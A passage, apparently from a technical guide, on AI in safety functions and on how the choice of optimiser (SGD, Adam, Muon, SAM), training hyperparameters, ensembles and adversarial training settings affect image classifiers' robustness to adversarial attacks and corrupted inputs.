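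The report also suggests three arrangements, which designers can combine: a backup without AI, a supervisor that restricts the AI to safe actions, and redundant models combined by voting. The report gives guidance rather than requirements. DIN lists a planned successor, TS 22440, whose first part will contain requirements for AI inside a safety function and for conventional functions that safeguard AI. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

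Engineers disagree about whether a safety claim should rely on the AI component at all. IET doubts that anyone could trust AI enough to let it replace conventional safety systems, and thinks testing alone is unlikely to demonstrate the failure rates that safety standards require. Flehmig and colleagues keep AI outside the safety function. Their system forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels, so that operators can act early, and an independent conventional system triggers a shutdown if the gas reaches a flammable concentration. They classify the forecasts as level D, which is debatable because the forecasts should make shutdowns rarer, and ISO/IEC's examples of level C include a change in how often the safety system has to act.

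Scholz and colleagues, from the chipmaker Infineon and a Fraunhofer institute, put the network inside a safety-critical function, where it replaces the physical position sensor at higher speeds to save money and space. They protect the network with robustness measures during development and monitoring during operation. So far they have evaluated it on a 6,000 rpm test motor, and the results show that the approach can work but not how often it fails in cars.

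The case for using conventional components instead of AI is stronger where they can do the job, because engineers can list their faults and test for them. For tasks such as recognising pedestrians, that case is weaker because without AI there may be no protection at all. Splitting the safety claim between the model and a monitor helps only to the extent that the developer can measure the share of the model's failures that the monitor catches.

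The safety claim for the packaging machine should rely on the metal guard. The camera is then at level C, because it is extra protection and the risk stays acceptable if it fails. If the camera replaced the guard, it would be at level A1. Workers could make the same change without telling anyone, by relying on the camera and leaving the guard too high. Before improving the network, the maker should consider a position switch that keeps the jaws still until the guard is low enough for the carton.

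## Choosing the optimiser

Many sets of weights can fit the training data equally well, and optimisers differ in which set they reach. Two networks with the same architecture, data and clean accuracy can therefore differ in how easily a small change to the input causes them to make errors. For convolutional networks, the evidence favours SGD or Muon over Adam. For transformers, the results conflict. The choice of optimiser seems to matter very little against transfer attacks.

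### The update rules

SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, usually with momentum and weight decay. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second:

$$M_t = \beta_1 M_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)G_t \qquad V_t = \beta_2 V_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)G_t^2$$

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t}+\epsilon}$$

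$W_t$ is the matrix of one layer's weights and $G_t$ is their gradient. The settings $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how slowly the averages change, and the hats mark averages that have been corrected for starting at zero. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The squaring and the division apply to each weight separately.

The division makes the step almost independent of the gradient's size. A weight with a constant gradient of 5 and one with a constant gradient of 0.005 both move by $\eta$ per step. RMSProp, an older method, divides the same way but doesn't average the gradient itself.

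If the developer adds weight decay to the gradient, as is usual with SGD, Adam divides the decay along with the gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so weights with large gradients hardly shrink. AdamW fixes this by first multiplying every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ and then taking the Adam step.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) adds a preliminary move to another optimiser, here SGD:

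$$\Delta_t = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(W_t)}{\|\nabla L(W_t)\|_2} \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\nabla L(W_t+\Delta_t)$$

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Each step needs two gradient computations instead of one.

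Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It adds up gradients with momentum, $M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t$, and splits the result into $P\Sigma Q^\top$, where $P$ and $Q$ contain directions and $\Sigma$ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each direction. Muon then sets all the singular values to 1:

$$W_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)W_t - \eta\,PQ^\top$$

Computing the exact split would be slow, so Muon approximates it. Yan and colleagues' version scales $M_t$ down to a matrix $X$, then repeatedly replaces $X$ with $\tfrac{3}{2}X-\tfrac{1}{2}XX^\top X$. Over three steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

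Muon is rarely the only optimiser in a training run. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Muon for the matrices inside their image networks and SGD or AdamW for the output layer, the embeddings and parameters that don't form a matrix.

One Adam step can make a layer far more sensitive in a single direction than one Muon step with the same $\eta$. In an extreme case, where every entry of a 512 by 512 gradient matrix has the same value, Adam changes every weight by $\eta$, and the spectral norm of that change is $512\eta$. The spectral norm of Muon's change is $\eta$.

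### How equal accuracy can hide unequal sensitivity

Suppose a linear model has 100 inputs. In the training data, the first input is $c$, the other 99 are each $c/100$, and the correct output is $c$. If all weights start at zero, SGD moves each weight in proportion to its input and ends with a weight of 0.99 on the first input and 0.0099 on each of the others. Adam moves all 100 weights equally, because it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, and ends with a weight of about 0.50 on each input.

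Both models answer every training example correctly. But changing an input by a vector of length 0.1 can move the SGD model's output by at most 0.1 and the Adam model's by at most 0.5, because the Adam model's weight vector is five times as long. The Adam model relies on 99 faint inputs that are hardly needed for the task. Muon would behave like SGD here, since the weight matrix has a single row and therefore only one singular value.

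Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, traced a similar effect in real data. They prove that for linear regression models that fit the data perfectly, the expected worst-case loss under an input change of length $\varepsilon$ is $\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\|w\|_2^2$, so the model with the shortest weight vector is the most robust. They also show that classifiers don't need much of the information in natural images. When they removed more than half of the frequency components from the training images, accuracy on the original test images stayed high.

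Their main experiment compared SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven data sets under ordinary training, with three runs each. They tried a wide range of learning rates for every optimiser and kept the model with the best validation accuracy. On each data set, the three optimisers produced models with similar accuracy on clean data, but the SGD models were clearly more accurate under random noise and under attacks in both the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. Further tests on vision transformers and on audio showed the same pattern.

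To test the explanation, Ma and colleagues added noise from one of ten frequency bands at a time. Noise in the lowest band, which carries most of a picture's content, hurt all the models about equally. Noise in higher bands did much more damage to the models trained with Adam and RMSProp. These models also tended to have larger Lipschitz constants.

This comparison is good evidence that the optimiser matters, because each optimiser was tuned and the runs were repeated. But SGD is not a substitute for adversarial training, so a developer who expects attacks also needs to know which optimiser works best during that training.

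### Results under adversarial training

Yan and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. Each training batch used either an $\ell_\infty$ attack or an $\ell_1$ attack, which limits the total size of the changes. The table gives union accuracy, the share of test pictures classified correctly under every attack tested. The first figure in each cell comes from the most robust saved version of the network (the best checkpoint), and the second from the end of training. Choosing the checkpoint by its robustness may inflate the first figure slightly.

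| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 (CNN, 11 million parameters) | 40.37 / 35.07 | 36.53 / 32.38 | 39.27 / 37.83 | – |
| WideResNet-34-10 (CNN, 48 million) | 37.74 / 31.36 | 37.15 / 34.99 | 37.89 / 37.09 | 40.64 / 40.52 |
| WideResNet-34-20 (CNN, 193 million) | 36.51 / 33.26 | 34.65 / 34.63 | 39.15 / 11.10 | – |
| ViT-B (transformer, 86 million) | 29.62 / 24.80 | 12.02 / 13.53 | 27.03 / 19.15 | 28.04 / 28.99 |
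| ViT-L (transformer, 303 million) | 32.50 / 26.64 | 11.23 / 10.59 | 28.18 / 21.64 | – |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet (CNN) | 20.17 / 7.76 | 2.49 / 6.35 | 16.21 / 2.50 | – |

SGD and Muon perform similarly on the CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, and which does better depends on when training stops. On PreActResNet-18, SGD leads by 1.1 points at the best checkpoint but trails by 2.8 at the end. Yan and colleagues describe no repeated runs, so the 0.15-point gap on WideResNet-34-10 is not evidence that either optimiser is better.

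Muon's worst result on CIFAR-10 came at the end of training the largest CNN, when accuracy under the $\ell_1$ attack had fallen from 47.7% to 11.1%. Accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack had fallen only from 40.0% to 37.9%, so a team monitoring that attack alone could have shipped the network without noticing the loss of $\ell_1$ robustness. Yan and colleagues recommend choosing the checkpoint by union accuracy on validation data.

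SAM deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, which presents Muon as the efficient alternative. On WideResNet-34-10, SAM had the highest union accuracy and lost almost none of it by the end of training. On ViT-B, it started slightly behind SGD but finished 4 points ahead. SAM's extra gradient computation would roughly double the work in ordinary training, but it adds little to adversarial training, where a ten-step attack already means eleven gradient computations per training step. In one comparison, SAM took only 12% longer than Muon.

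Training against the $\ell_\infty$ attack alone gave Muon a clearer lead on the wide CNNs. On WideResNet-34-10, accuracy under that attack was 46.7% for Muon, 46.1% for SAM, 44.1% for SGD and 42.5% for AdamW. Under the $\ell_1$ attack, which was not used in this training, Muon reached only 4.9% and SGD 8.0%. For Muon, SGD and AdamW, the paper also reports AutoAttack results that match the $\ell_\infty$ figures to two decimal places. AutoAttack includes further attacks that would normally find at least a few more failures, so these matching results do not independently confirm the $\ell_\infty$ figures.

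The AdamW results are the least reliable part of the comparison. Yan and colleagues give a single starting learning rate of 1.0 for all the CNNs on CIFAR-10, and don't describe tuning it separately for each optimiser. At that rate, an AdamW step would change a typical weight by about 1, which is very large for a neural network. If the AdamW runs used this rate, they were at a severe disadvantage.

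On ViT-B, AdamW reached a clean accuracy of only 27%, so the network had hardly learned the task. This probably reflects the settings more than the optimiser, because both robust ImageNet transformers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* were trained with AdamW.

Tuning may also explain part of SGD's lead on ImageNet, where SGD worked with an initial learning rate of 1.0, while Muon and AdamW needed 0.0001. Yan and colleagues say that Muon needs further tuning at this scale before anyone can draw firm conclusions.

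### A ceiling too high to certify anything

Yan and colleagues also offer a theory of why Muon should help. Each step first shrinks the weight matrix by the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ and then adds a change whose spectral norm is about 1, multiplied by $\eta$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|W_{t+1}\|_2 \le (1-\eta\lambda)\|W_t\|_2 + \eta$$

The shrinking and the growth balance when $\eta\lambda\|W\|_2=\eta$, so a layer whose spectral norm starts below $1/\lambda$ can never exceed that value. AdamW has no comparable limit on the spectral norm.

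With a weight decay of 0.0005, the ceiling on each layer's norm is 2,000, or about 2,200 with an allowance for Muon's approximation. The product of the layers' norms limits the network's Lipschitz constant, so three layers at 2,000 would allow a constant of 8 billion. A margin of 2 would then certify a radius of less than a billionth. To lower the ceiling to 1, the developer would need a weight decay of 1, which is 2,000 times as large.

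The ceiling doesn't explain the experimental results either. The largest layer norms in the trained networks were between 1 and 55 for every optimiser, so none reached the ceiling. On PreActResNet-18, AdamW had the smallest norms of the three optimisers but the lowest robustness, including under the $\ell_2$ attack. Robustness also depends on the margins, so small norms alone don't ensure it.

A second measurement, the condition number, fits the results better. It is a layer's largest singular value divided by its smallest, so it shows how unevenly the layer scales different input directions. On PreActResNet-18, it stayed near 5 for SGD and Muon but rose to about 50 for AdamW within 30 passes over the data. This result comes from one network, and the rise could be another symptom of badly chosen settings, but a developer can easily track the condition number during training.

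### Corrupted pictures and misspelt text

Ruan and colleagues made the most relevant comparison for systems that face dirt, blur and typing errors rather than attackers. They trained image classifiers on ordinary ImageNet pictures and tested them on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five severity levels. They also trained two language models and tested them on text with added, missing, swapped and mistyped letters. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better.

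| Model | Test | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | 28.5% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | 54.1% | 49.2% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Perplexity on misspelt text | 39.7 | – | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium (354 million) | Perplexity on misspelt text | 33.6 | – | 31.9 |

"Adam" means AdamW for the two image models. Ruan and colleagues left SGD out of the language tests because it doesn't train language models effectively. All the figures except those for GPT-2 Medium are averages of three runs.

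On the CNN, Muon and SGD were practically tied. Muon did better on noise and weather effects, while SGD did better on blur and digital distortions such as compression. Both beat Adam by more than 3 points, in line with Ma and colleagues' findings. On the transformer, however, Adam beat SGD by 5 points, whereas SGD did better in Ma and colleagues' transformer tests. They compared models with similar clean accuracy, and SGD often trains transformers poorly, so the SGD transformer here may have been a worse classifier overall.

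The same doubt applies to Muon's lead. The results table for corrupted inputs doesn't include clean accuracy, and a model that predicts clean text better will usually predict misspelt text better too. The figures show that Muon produced the better model for corrupted inputs, which may be all a developer needs to know, but not that corruption reduces a Muon model's accuracy less.

Ruan and colleagues support their case with measurements of the margin, the gap between the right class's score and the highest wrong one. At the last layer of ViT-S, it averaged 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. But a larger margin helps only if the scores don't also become more sensitive to the input.

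Their theory explains how the margins could come to differ. Suppose classes come in groups of $n$, as breeds of dog do, and each input has a part of strength $a$ that marks the group and a part of strength $b$ that marks the class. In a one-layer model, the ratio between how strongly the classifier separates groups and how strongly it separates classes within a group is

$$\text{Muon: } \sqrt{1+\frac{a^2n}{b^2}} \qquad\qquad \text{Adam: } 1+\frac{an}{b}$$

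With equal strengths and 100 classes per group, the ratio is about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam. A Muon classifier therefore emphasises the fine distinctions relatively more. Ruan and colleagues prove that it has a larger average margin than an Adam classifier at the same training loss. The proof assumes infinitely small steps without momentum, so it describes a mechanism but can't predict the size of the effect in a real network.

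### A finding of almost no effect

Zimmer and Karame write that earlier studies found only a minimal effect of the optimiser, the architecture and the scheduler (the rule that changes the learning rate during training). They cite *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024), whose experiment was designed to answer a different question from the comparisons above.

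Andreina and colleagues built ensembles of three, five or seven networks and averaged their outputs. Each network was trained in the ordinary way on its own share of the data. In some ensembles all the networks used the same optimiser, while in others each used one picked at random from nine, including SGD, Adam and RMSProp but not AdamW or Muon. The attacker used substitute models to prepare input changes of up to 8/255. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each kind of variety added to robust accuracy.

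On CIFAR-10, mixing optimisers changed robust accuracy by −0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.3 to +1.0). Mixing architectures added 0.8 points and mixing schedulers subtracted 0.9, but neither effect was clearly different from zero. Tuning each network's learning rate, momentum and weight decay separately was associated with a gain of 34.5 points. Unlike the baseline ensembles, those networks also trained on separate data, so the whole gain can't be attributed to tuning.

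The experiment shows that mixing optimisers gives an ensemble no extra protection against transfer attacks, but it doesn't show that all optimisers are equally good. If ensembles trained with one optimiser withstood 70% of attacks and ensembles trained with another withstood 50%, mixed ensembles might well withstand 60%, and a regression on optimiser variety would show no effect.

The threat model matters too. A transfer attack works better the more the target's gradients resemble those of the substitute network, while a white-box attack uses the target's own gradients and exploits whatever sensitivity the optimiser has left. Yan and colleagues' transfer tests support this distinction. They used images prepared on an ordinary network to attack WideResNet-34-10 networks adversarially trained against the $\ell_\infty$ attack. Accuracy under attack was 79.8% with Muon, 76.4% with SGD and 66.6%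 with AdamW, compared with clean accuracies of 83.2%, 80.0% and 69.9%. The attack therefore lowered each network's accuracy by 3.3 to 3.6 points, and Muon's lead came almost entirely from its higher clean accuracy.

A developer who is concerned only about transfer attacks can therefore choose the optimiser for clean accuracy and concentrate on tuning its settings. None of these studies compares optimisers specifically under query attacks, which a worker at the packaging machine could carry out.

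### A fair comparison

Ruan and colleagues' protocol is a good model. They gave each optimiser the same search, with 15 learning rates from 0.0001 to 5 for ResNet-18, and then retrained the best setting three times. They chose the settings by clean validation results, however, and a developer who needs robustness should choose by robustness. A comparison could go as follows:

1. Fix the architecture, the training method and the total computing time. Count hours instead of passes over the data, because SAM does more work in each pass.
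2. Shortlist two or three optimisers. For a CNN, start with SGD with momentum and Muon. For a transformer, start with AdamW and Muon, and include SGD if the training is adversarial. Add SAM if it fits the time limit.
3. Give each optimiser the same number of trials over its own range of learning rates and weight decays. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, extend the range.
4. Score every trial on validation data by the measure in the requirements. If the threat model includes several norms, use union accuracy.
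5. Retrain each optimiser's best setting at least three times. Record the results at both the chosen checkpoint and the end of training.
6. Choose the optimiser with the best score if its lead is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Otherwise take the one that the team knows best.

The third step can take a long time. One adversarial training run of WideResNet-34-20 took about 52 hours, so 15 full trials for each of three optimisers would take more than three months on the same hardware. Shorter trials save time but can distort the result. On PreActResNet-18, Muon reached a union accuracy of 40% to 44% within 10 to 15 passes, when SGD was still between 25% and 35%, but the two were about level by the end. A team that compared them after 15 passes would have picked Muon, mistaking its faster early progress for greater robustness. Short trials are enough to rule out bad learning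 rates for a single optimiser, but comparing optimisers requires full runs.

The packaging machine's classifier is small enough for every trial to be a full training run. If it is a CNN, its maker should start with SGD, try Muon, and compare how many hands the two trained models miss through a dirty lens and in poor light.

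## Setting the training hyperparameters

A developer who has chosen SGD still has to set the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size, and decide when to stop training. In ordinary training, a very low learning rate makes a network much harder to fool with transfer attacks but easier to fool with query attacks. In adversarial training, a poorly chosen weight decay or too many passes over the data can lower robust accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points while clean accuracy stays level or rises.

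### Learning rate, batch size and curvature

Suppose the loss depends on a single weight $w$ and equals $\tfrac12 Sw^2$, where $S$ measures how sharply the loss curves. The gradient is $Sw$, so one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to $(1-\eta S)w$. If $\eta S$ is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it. Training can therefore settle only where $S$ is below $2/\eta$. This limit is 20 when $\eta$ is 0.1 and 20,000 when $\eta$ is 0.0001.

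In a real network, the sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). When every step uses all the training data, the sharpness rises to about $2/\eta$ and hovers there. For training with small batches, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, measured the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient. The average of these values settled at $2/\eta$ for every batch size. The sharpness of the full loss stayed below $2/\eta$ and was lowest with the smallest batches.

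Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derived a formula for the level it reaches:

$$S \approx \frac{2}{\eta} - \frac{\eta\,\beta\,\sigma^2}{4\alpha}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise in the direction of greatest curvature, $\alpha$ is the rate at which training would otherwise sharpen the solution, and $\beta$ is the strength of the effect that flattens it again. The variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. At a learning rate of 0.01 the ceiling is 200, so a sharpness of 160 with a batch size of 128 leaves a gap of 40. Halving the batch size to 64 doubles the gap to 80 and lowers the sharpness to 120, provided $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. The theory assumes a constant learning rate, but most developers lower the rate during training, which raises the ceiling.

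The loss's curvature with respect to the weights matters for robustness because it is related to its curvature with respect to the input. A network's first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes the result by $W\delta$, and a suitable small change to $W$ would have the same effect. If small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, small changes to the input can't affect it much either. Zimmer and Karame checked this on 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that the loss curved more sharply with respect to the input when they trained at lower learning rates. They expected higher weight decay and momentum, like higher learning rates, to give smoother models.

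Sharpness, the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, is a poor substitute for a robustness test. For example, a model that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ gives the same outputs with $a=b=1$ as with $a=10$, $b=0.1$, so the two versions are equally robust. Under a squared-error loss, however, the curvature with respect to $b$ is 100 times greater in the second. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a robustness certificate based only on curvature is wrong by a factor of more than 210.

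### Smooth models under query and transfer attacks

A query attacker searches the target model itself for a change that flips its answer. Let $c$ be the rise in loss needed to flip it, $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and $\sigma_x$ the largest curvature there. Zimmer and Karame use an earlier result that the smallest successful change $\delta$ satisfies

$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{c}{\|g\|} - 2\sigma_x\frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

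With $c = 1$ and a gradient of length 2, the attacker must move the input by at least 0.5 if the curvature is zero. If the curvature is 1, the formula guarantees only 0.25. A smoother model can therefore force the attacker to make a larger change, which is harder to find with a limited number of queries.

A transfer attacker searches for adversarial inputs on substitute models, never on the target, so success depends on how closely the target's gradients match those of the substitutes. A small change along a substitute's gradient raises the target's loss in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. At a cosine of 0.25, the change has a quarter of the effect of the best change of the same length. Zimmer and Karame compared targets with a substitute trained at a learning rate of 0.1. The median cosine was about 0.25 for targets trained at high learning rates and fell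 towards zero as the target's learning rate decreased.

This protection depends partly on the attacker's choices. Zimmer and Karame's ten substitutes had various architectures, but all used default training settings. An attacker who guessed that the target was trained with a low learning rate could train substitutes the same way, which might remove some of the protection.

### Changing one setting at a time

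Zimmer and Karame trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, for up to 200 passes over the data. Their default settings were a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005, a momentum of 0.9 and a batch size of 128. They varied one setting at a time and trained each version three times.

They then attacked 1,000 test images with a budget of 8/255. For the transfer attack, they looked for changes that fooled all ten substitutes, even when the changes varied slightly. The query attack, SquareAttack, tries random square patches, reads the model's output scores and keeps the patches that help. They allowed it 500 queries per image.

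| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

The effect on transfer attacks is large and appears only at learning rates well below 0.01. The effect on query attacks is smaller, and part of it comes from the loss of clean accuracy. The network trained at a learning rate of 0.0001 kept 16% of its correct answers under the query attack, compared with 27% at the default rate.

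The other settings had less consistent effects on a single network. Accuracy under the transfer attack rose to 27% with a batch size of 2,048, but varying momentum between 0.8 and 0.95 made no difference. A weight decay of 0.000004 gave 41% accuracy, but halving it gave 27% and doubling it gave 18%, so the peak may be due to chance.

On ImageNet, the protection comes with much larger losses on other accuracy measures, a trade-off few developers would accept. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.002 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 21%, but cut clean accuracy from 69% to 56% and accuracy under the query attack from 34% to 23%.

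### Searching for a compromise

Zimmer and Karame then varied all four settings together, looking for combinations that did well against both attacks. They used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several goals. It starts with a group of combinations, trains and tests a model for each, and favours those on the Pareto front. It then mixes and randomly alters the favoured combinations to produce the next group. Over five rounds of 20, the search covered 100 combinations.

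The search aimed to maximise each model's clean accuracy and the lower of its accuracies under transfer and query attacks. A model with 60% accuracy against transfer attacks and 10% against query attacks therefore scored 10% for robustness, below a model with 30% against both. Zimmer and Karame then picked the most robust setting whose clean accuracy was at most 5 percentage points below the average for a single network.

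The chosen setting reached 87% clean accuracy, 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack, compared with averages of 92%, 8% and 28% over the settings in the one-at-a-time experiments. The gain against transfer attacks is clearly real, but the 2-point gain against query attacks probably isn't, because the default setting's accuracy under query attack is 26%, 28%, 29% and 34% in four of the paper's tables. The search is still useful because it improved resistance to transfer attacks without weakening resistance to query attacks.

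The chosen learning rate was 0.129, slightly above the default. The batch size was 1,024 and the weight decay about 0.00002. The ratio of learning rate to batch size was about a sixth of its default value, and the product of learning rate and weight decay was about an eighteenth of its default. A developer tuning only the learning rate would have missed this combination.

Adversarial training did much better, with 86% clean accuracy, 69% under the transfer attack and 68% under the query attack. It can take up to 40 hours on a graphics card per model, whereas the tuned configurations needed an average of 41 passes of ordinary training. But that figure excludes the search for those configurations, which involved training and attacking 100 models. A developer who has to repeat the search for a new task may save little or no computation.

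Zimmer and Karame report no white-box test, even in their appendix. Tuned settings are therefore no defence for a model with public weights. In the architecture experiments, a 20-step white-box attack with the same budget reduced an ordinary NSGA-Net's accuracy to zero, and nothing in the tuning results suggests that a better learning rate would prevent this.

### Ensembles as a defence

Zimmer and Karame also tested ensembles of three, five and seven networks. In some, every network trained on all the data and only the random starting weights differed. In others, each network trained on its own share of the data, either a random share or one with an uneven mix of classes.

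Training several networks on the same data gave no protection against transfer attacks at the default settings. Accuracy stayed at 0% when the number of networks rose from one to seven, because a change that fools one of them usually fools the others. Against query attacks, accuracy rose from 26% to 40%.

Separate data made a much larger difference. With random shares and default settings, accuracy under the transfer attack was 7% for three networks, 45% for five and 63% for seven. Clean accuracy fell from 92% to 86% over the same range because each network had less training data. Zimmer and Karame attribute the protection to gradients that differ more between networks and to less smooth solutions. They didn't test a single network trained on one share, so it isn't clear how much of the protection comes from averaging and how much from training on less data.

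The table compares the best setting for each type with adversarial training:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, tuned | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Seven networks, same data, tuned | 90% | 47% | 46% |
| Five networks, random shares, tuned | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Three networks, uneven shares, tuned | 90% | 51% | 47% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

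No ensemble matched adversarial training on either attack, though some had higher clean accuracy. The tuned settings follow no common pattern. The four weight decays differ by a factor of almost 2,000, so a developer can't copy the setting for one type of ensemble to another.

An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for each answer. On the packaging machine, running seven networks one after another at 20 ms each would take 140 ms, which exceeds the 100 ms deadline.

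### Budget and attack steps in adversarial training

Adversarial training adds two hyperparameters, the perturbation budget and the number of attack steps. The threat model should determine the budget, but a larger budget makes training harder to manage. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting, the loss of robust accuracy late in training, was much more severe with a budget of 8/255 than with 2/255.

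The usual attack takes ten steps of 2/255, so it can move a colour value by up to 20/255, enough to cross the whole allowed range from −8/255 to +8/255. Weaker attacks make training faster but can reduce robustness in a way that is easy to overlook. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* tested a method that stops the attack early on images that already fool the network. For a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to about 86%, and accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by less than one percentage point. But accuracy under the stronger AutoAttack fell from 48.5% to between 46.0% and 46.6%.

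Training with a single attack step can cause catastrophic overfitting, which limited how deep the RobArch networks could be. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass over the data. There was no sign of this in the training figures, and even robust accuracy measured with a three-step attack had misleadingly risen to 86%.

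Pan repeated the run and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% and accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a robust version of the network to the collapsed one. Along the way, the network lost about three quarters of its robustness but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, so the loss did almost nothing to steer training back towards the robust weights.

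The version that stayed robust throughout the collapse was a running average of the weights, which many developers keep anyway. At each step, the average keeps 99.95% of its old value and takes 0.05% from the current weights, so it reflects roughly the last 2,000 steps. Pan's remedy is to test the network with a multi-step attack after every pass through the training data and to replace the weights with the running average if robust accuracy has dropped too far.

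Pan's single-step method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the remedy and in none with it. On CIFAR-100, the method with the remedy slightly outperformed multi-step training while using about half the computation. But the remedy doesn't prevent collapse in the simplest form of single-step training, where the average eventually drifts too. Ordinary weight penalties don't help either, according to *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026). Developers who use single-step training should therefore always run the multi-step test after each pass.

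### Weight decay and batch size

Before 2020, researchers paid little attention to such settings. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* listed more than 20 published methods and found weight decays of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005, often without a stated reason. On a wide ResNet, these values gave accuracies of 46.4%, 48.7% and 52.2% respectively under AutoAttack. Changing the weight decay of TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training, from 0.0002 to 0.0005 raised its accuracy on the same network by 2 to 3 percentage points. Some published improvements were no larger than that, so they may have come from the settings rather than the new methods.

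Larger weight decay helped here against white-box attacks on adversarially trained networks. Zimmer and Karame chose a value 24 times smaller than 0.0005 for their single network, but they studied black-box attacks on ordinary networks, so the two results don't contradict each other. A developer needs to know which case applies before copying either value.

The effect of batch size depends mainly on the learning rate. When *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* raised the batch size from 128 to 512 and kept the learning rate at 0.1, the wide ResNet's accuracy under PGD fell from 56.6% to 50.2%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the loss of robustness. Raising the learning rate to 0.4 as well brought accuracy under PGD back to 55.5%. This fits the theory of curvature, in which larger batches give sharper solutions and higher learning rates give flatter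 ones.

Label smoothing, which trains the network towards a target such as 90% confidence instead of 100%, added 0.5 to 1 point. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start made almost no difference.

*Robust Alignment* (2026) still uses nearly the same recipe for CIFAR-10: SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005, a batch size of 128, and 110 epochs, with the learning rate cut after epochs 100 and 105. This recipe is a sensible starting point for small images, but nobody has shown that it is best for other data.

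Model size and training time also have to be chosen together. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used 238 training runs to predict robustness from model size and the amount and quality of the data. It found that the best earlier CIFAR-10 model was too large for its computing budget, and matched that model's robustness with 20% less computation.

### When to stop

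Rice and colleagues saw robust accuracy peak after the first cut in the learning rate. A developer can find this peak without test data by holding back some of the training images. When they did this with a ResNet-18, holding back 1,000 images and stopping at the checkpoint that did best on them, robust accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

They also tried to prevent the decline after the peak, so that training could run to the end. With the best weight decay they could find, the final robust accuracy was only 44.8%. Masking out a patch of the training images and blending pairs of images each reached about 51%. Lowering the learning rate more gradually did not prevent the decline and also lowered the peak. Only adding 500,000 images with machine-generated labels clearly beat early stopping, reaching 59.8%. The developer still had to pick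 the right checkpoint, because results varied widely from one pass through the data to the next.

Later work has reduced this problem without solving it. Yan and colleagues still saw large losses in robustness between the best and last checkpoints with several optimisers. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training and says that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve it. It lists sharp loss landscapes and the memorising of individual examples among the likely causes. Sharp landscapes may help explain the timing of the overfitting, since cutting the learning rate allows sharper solutions.

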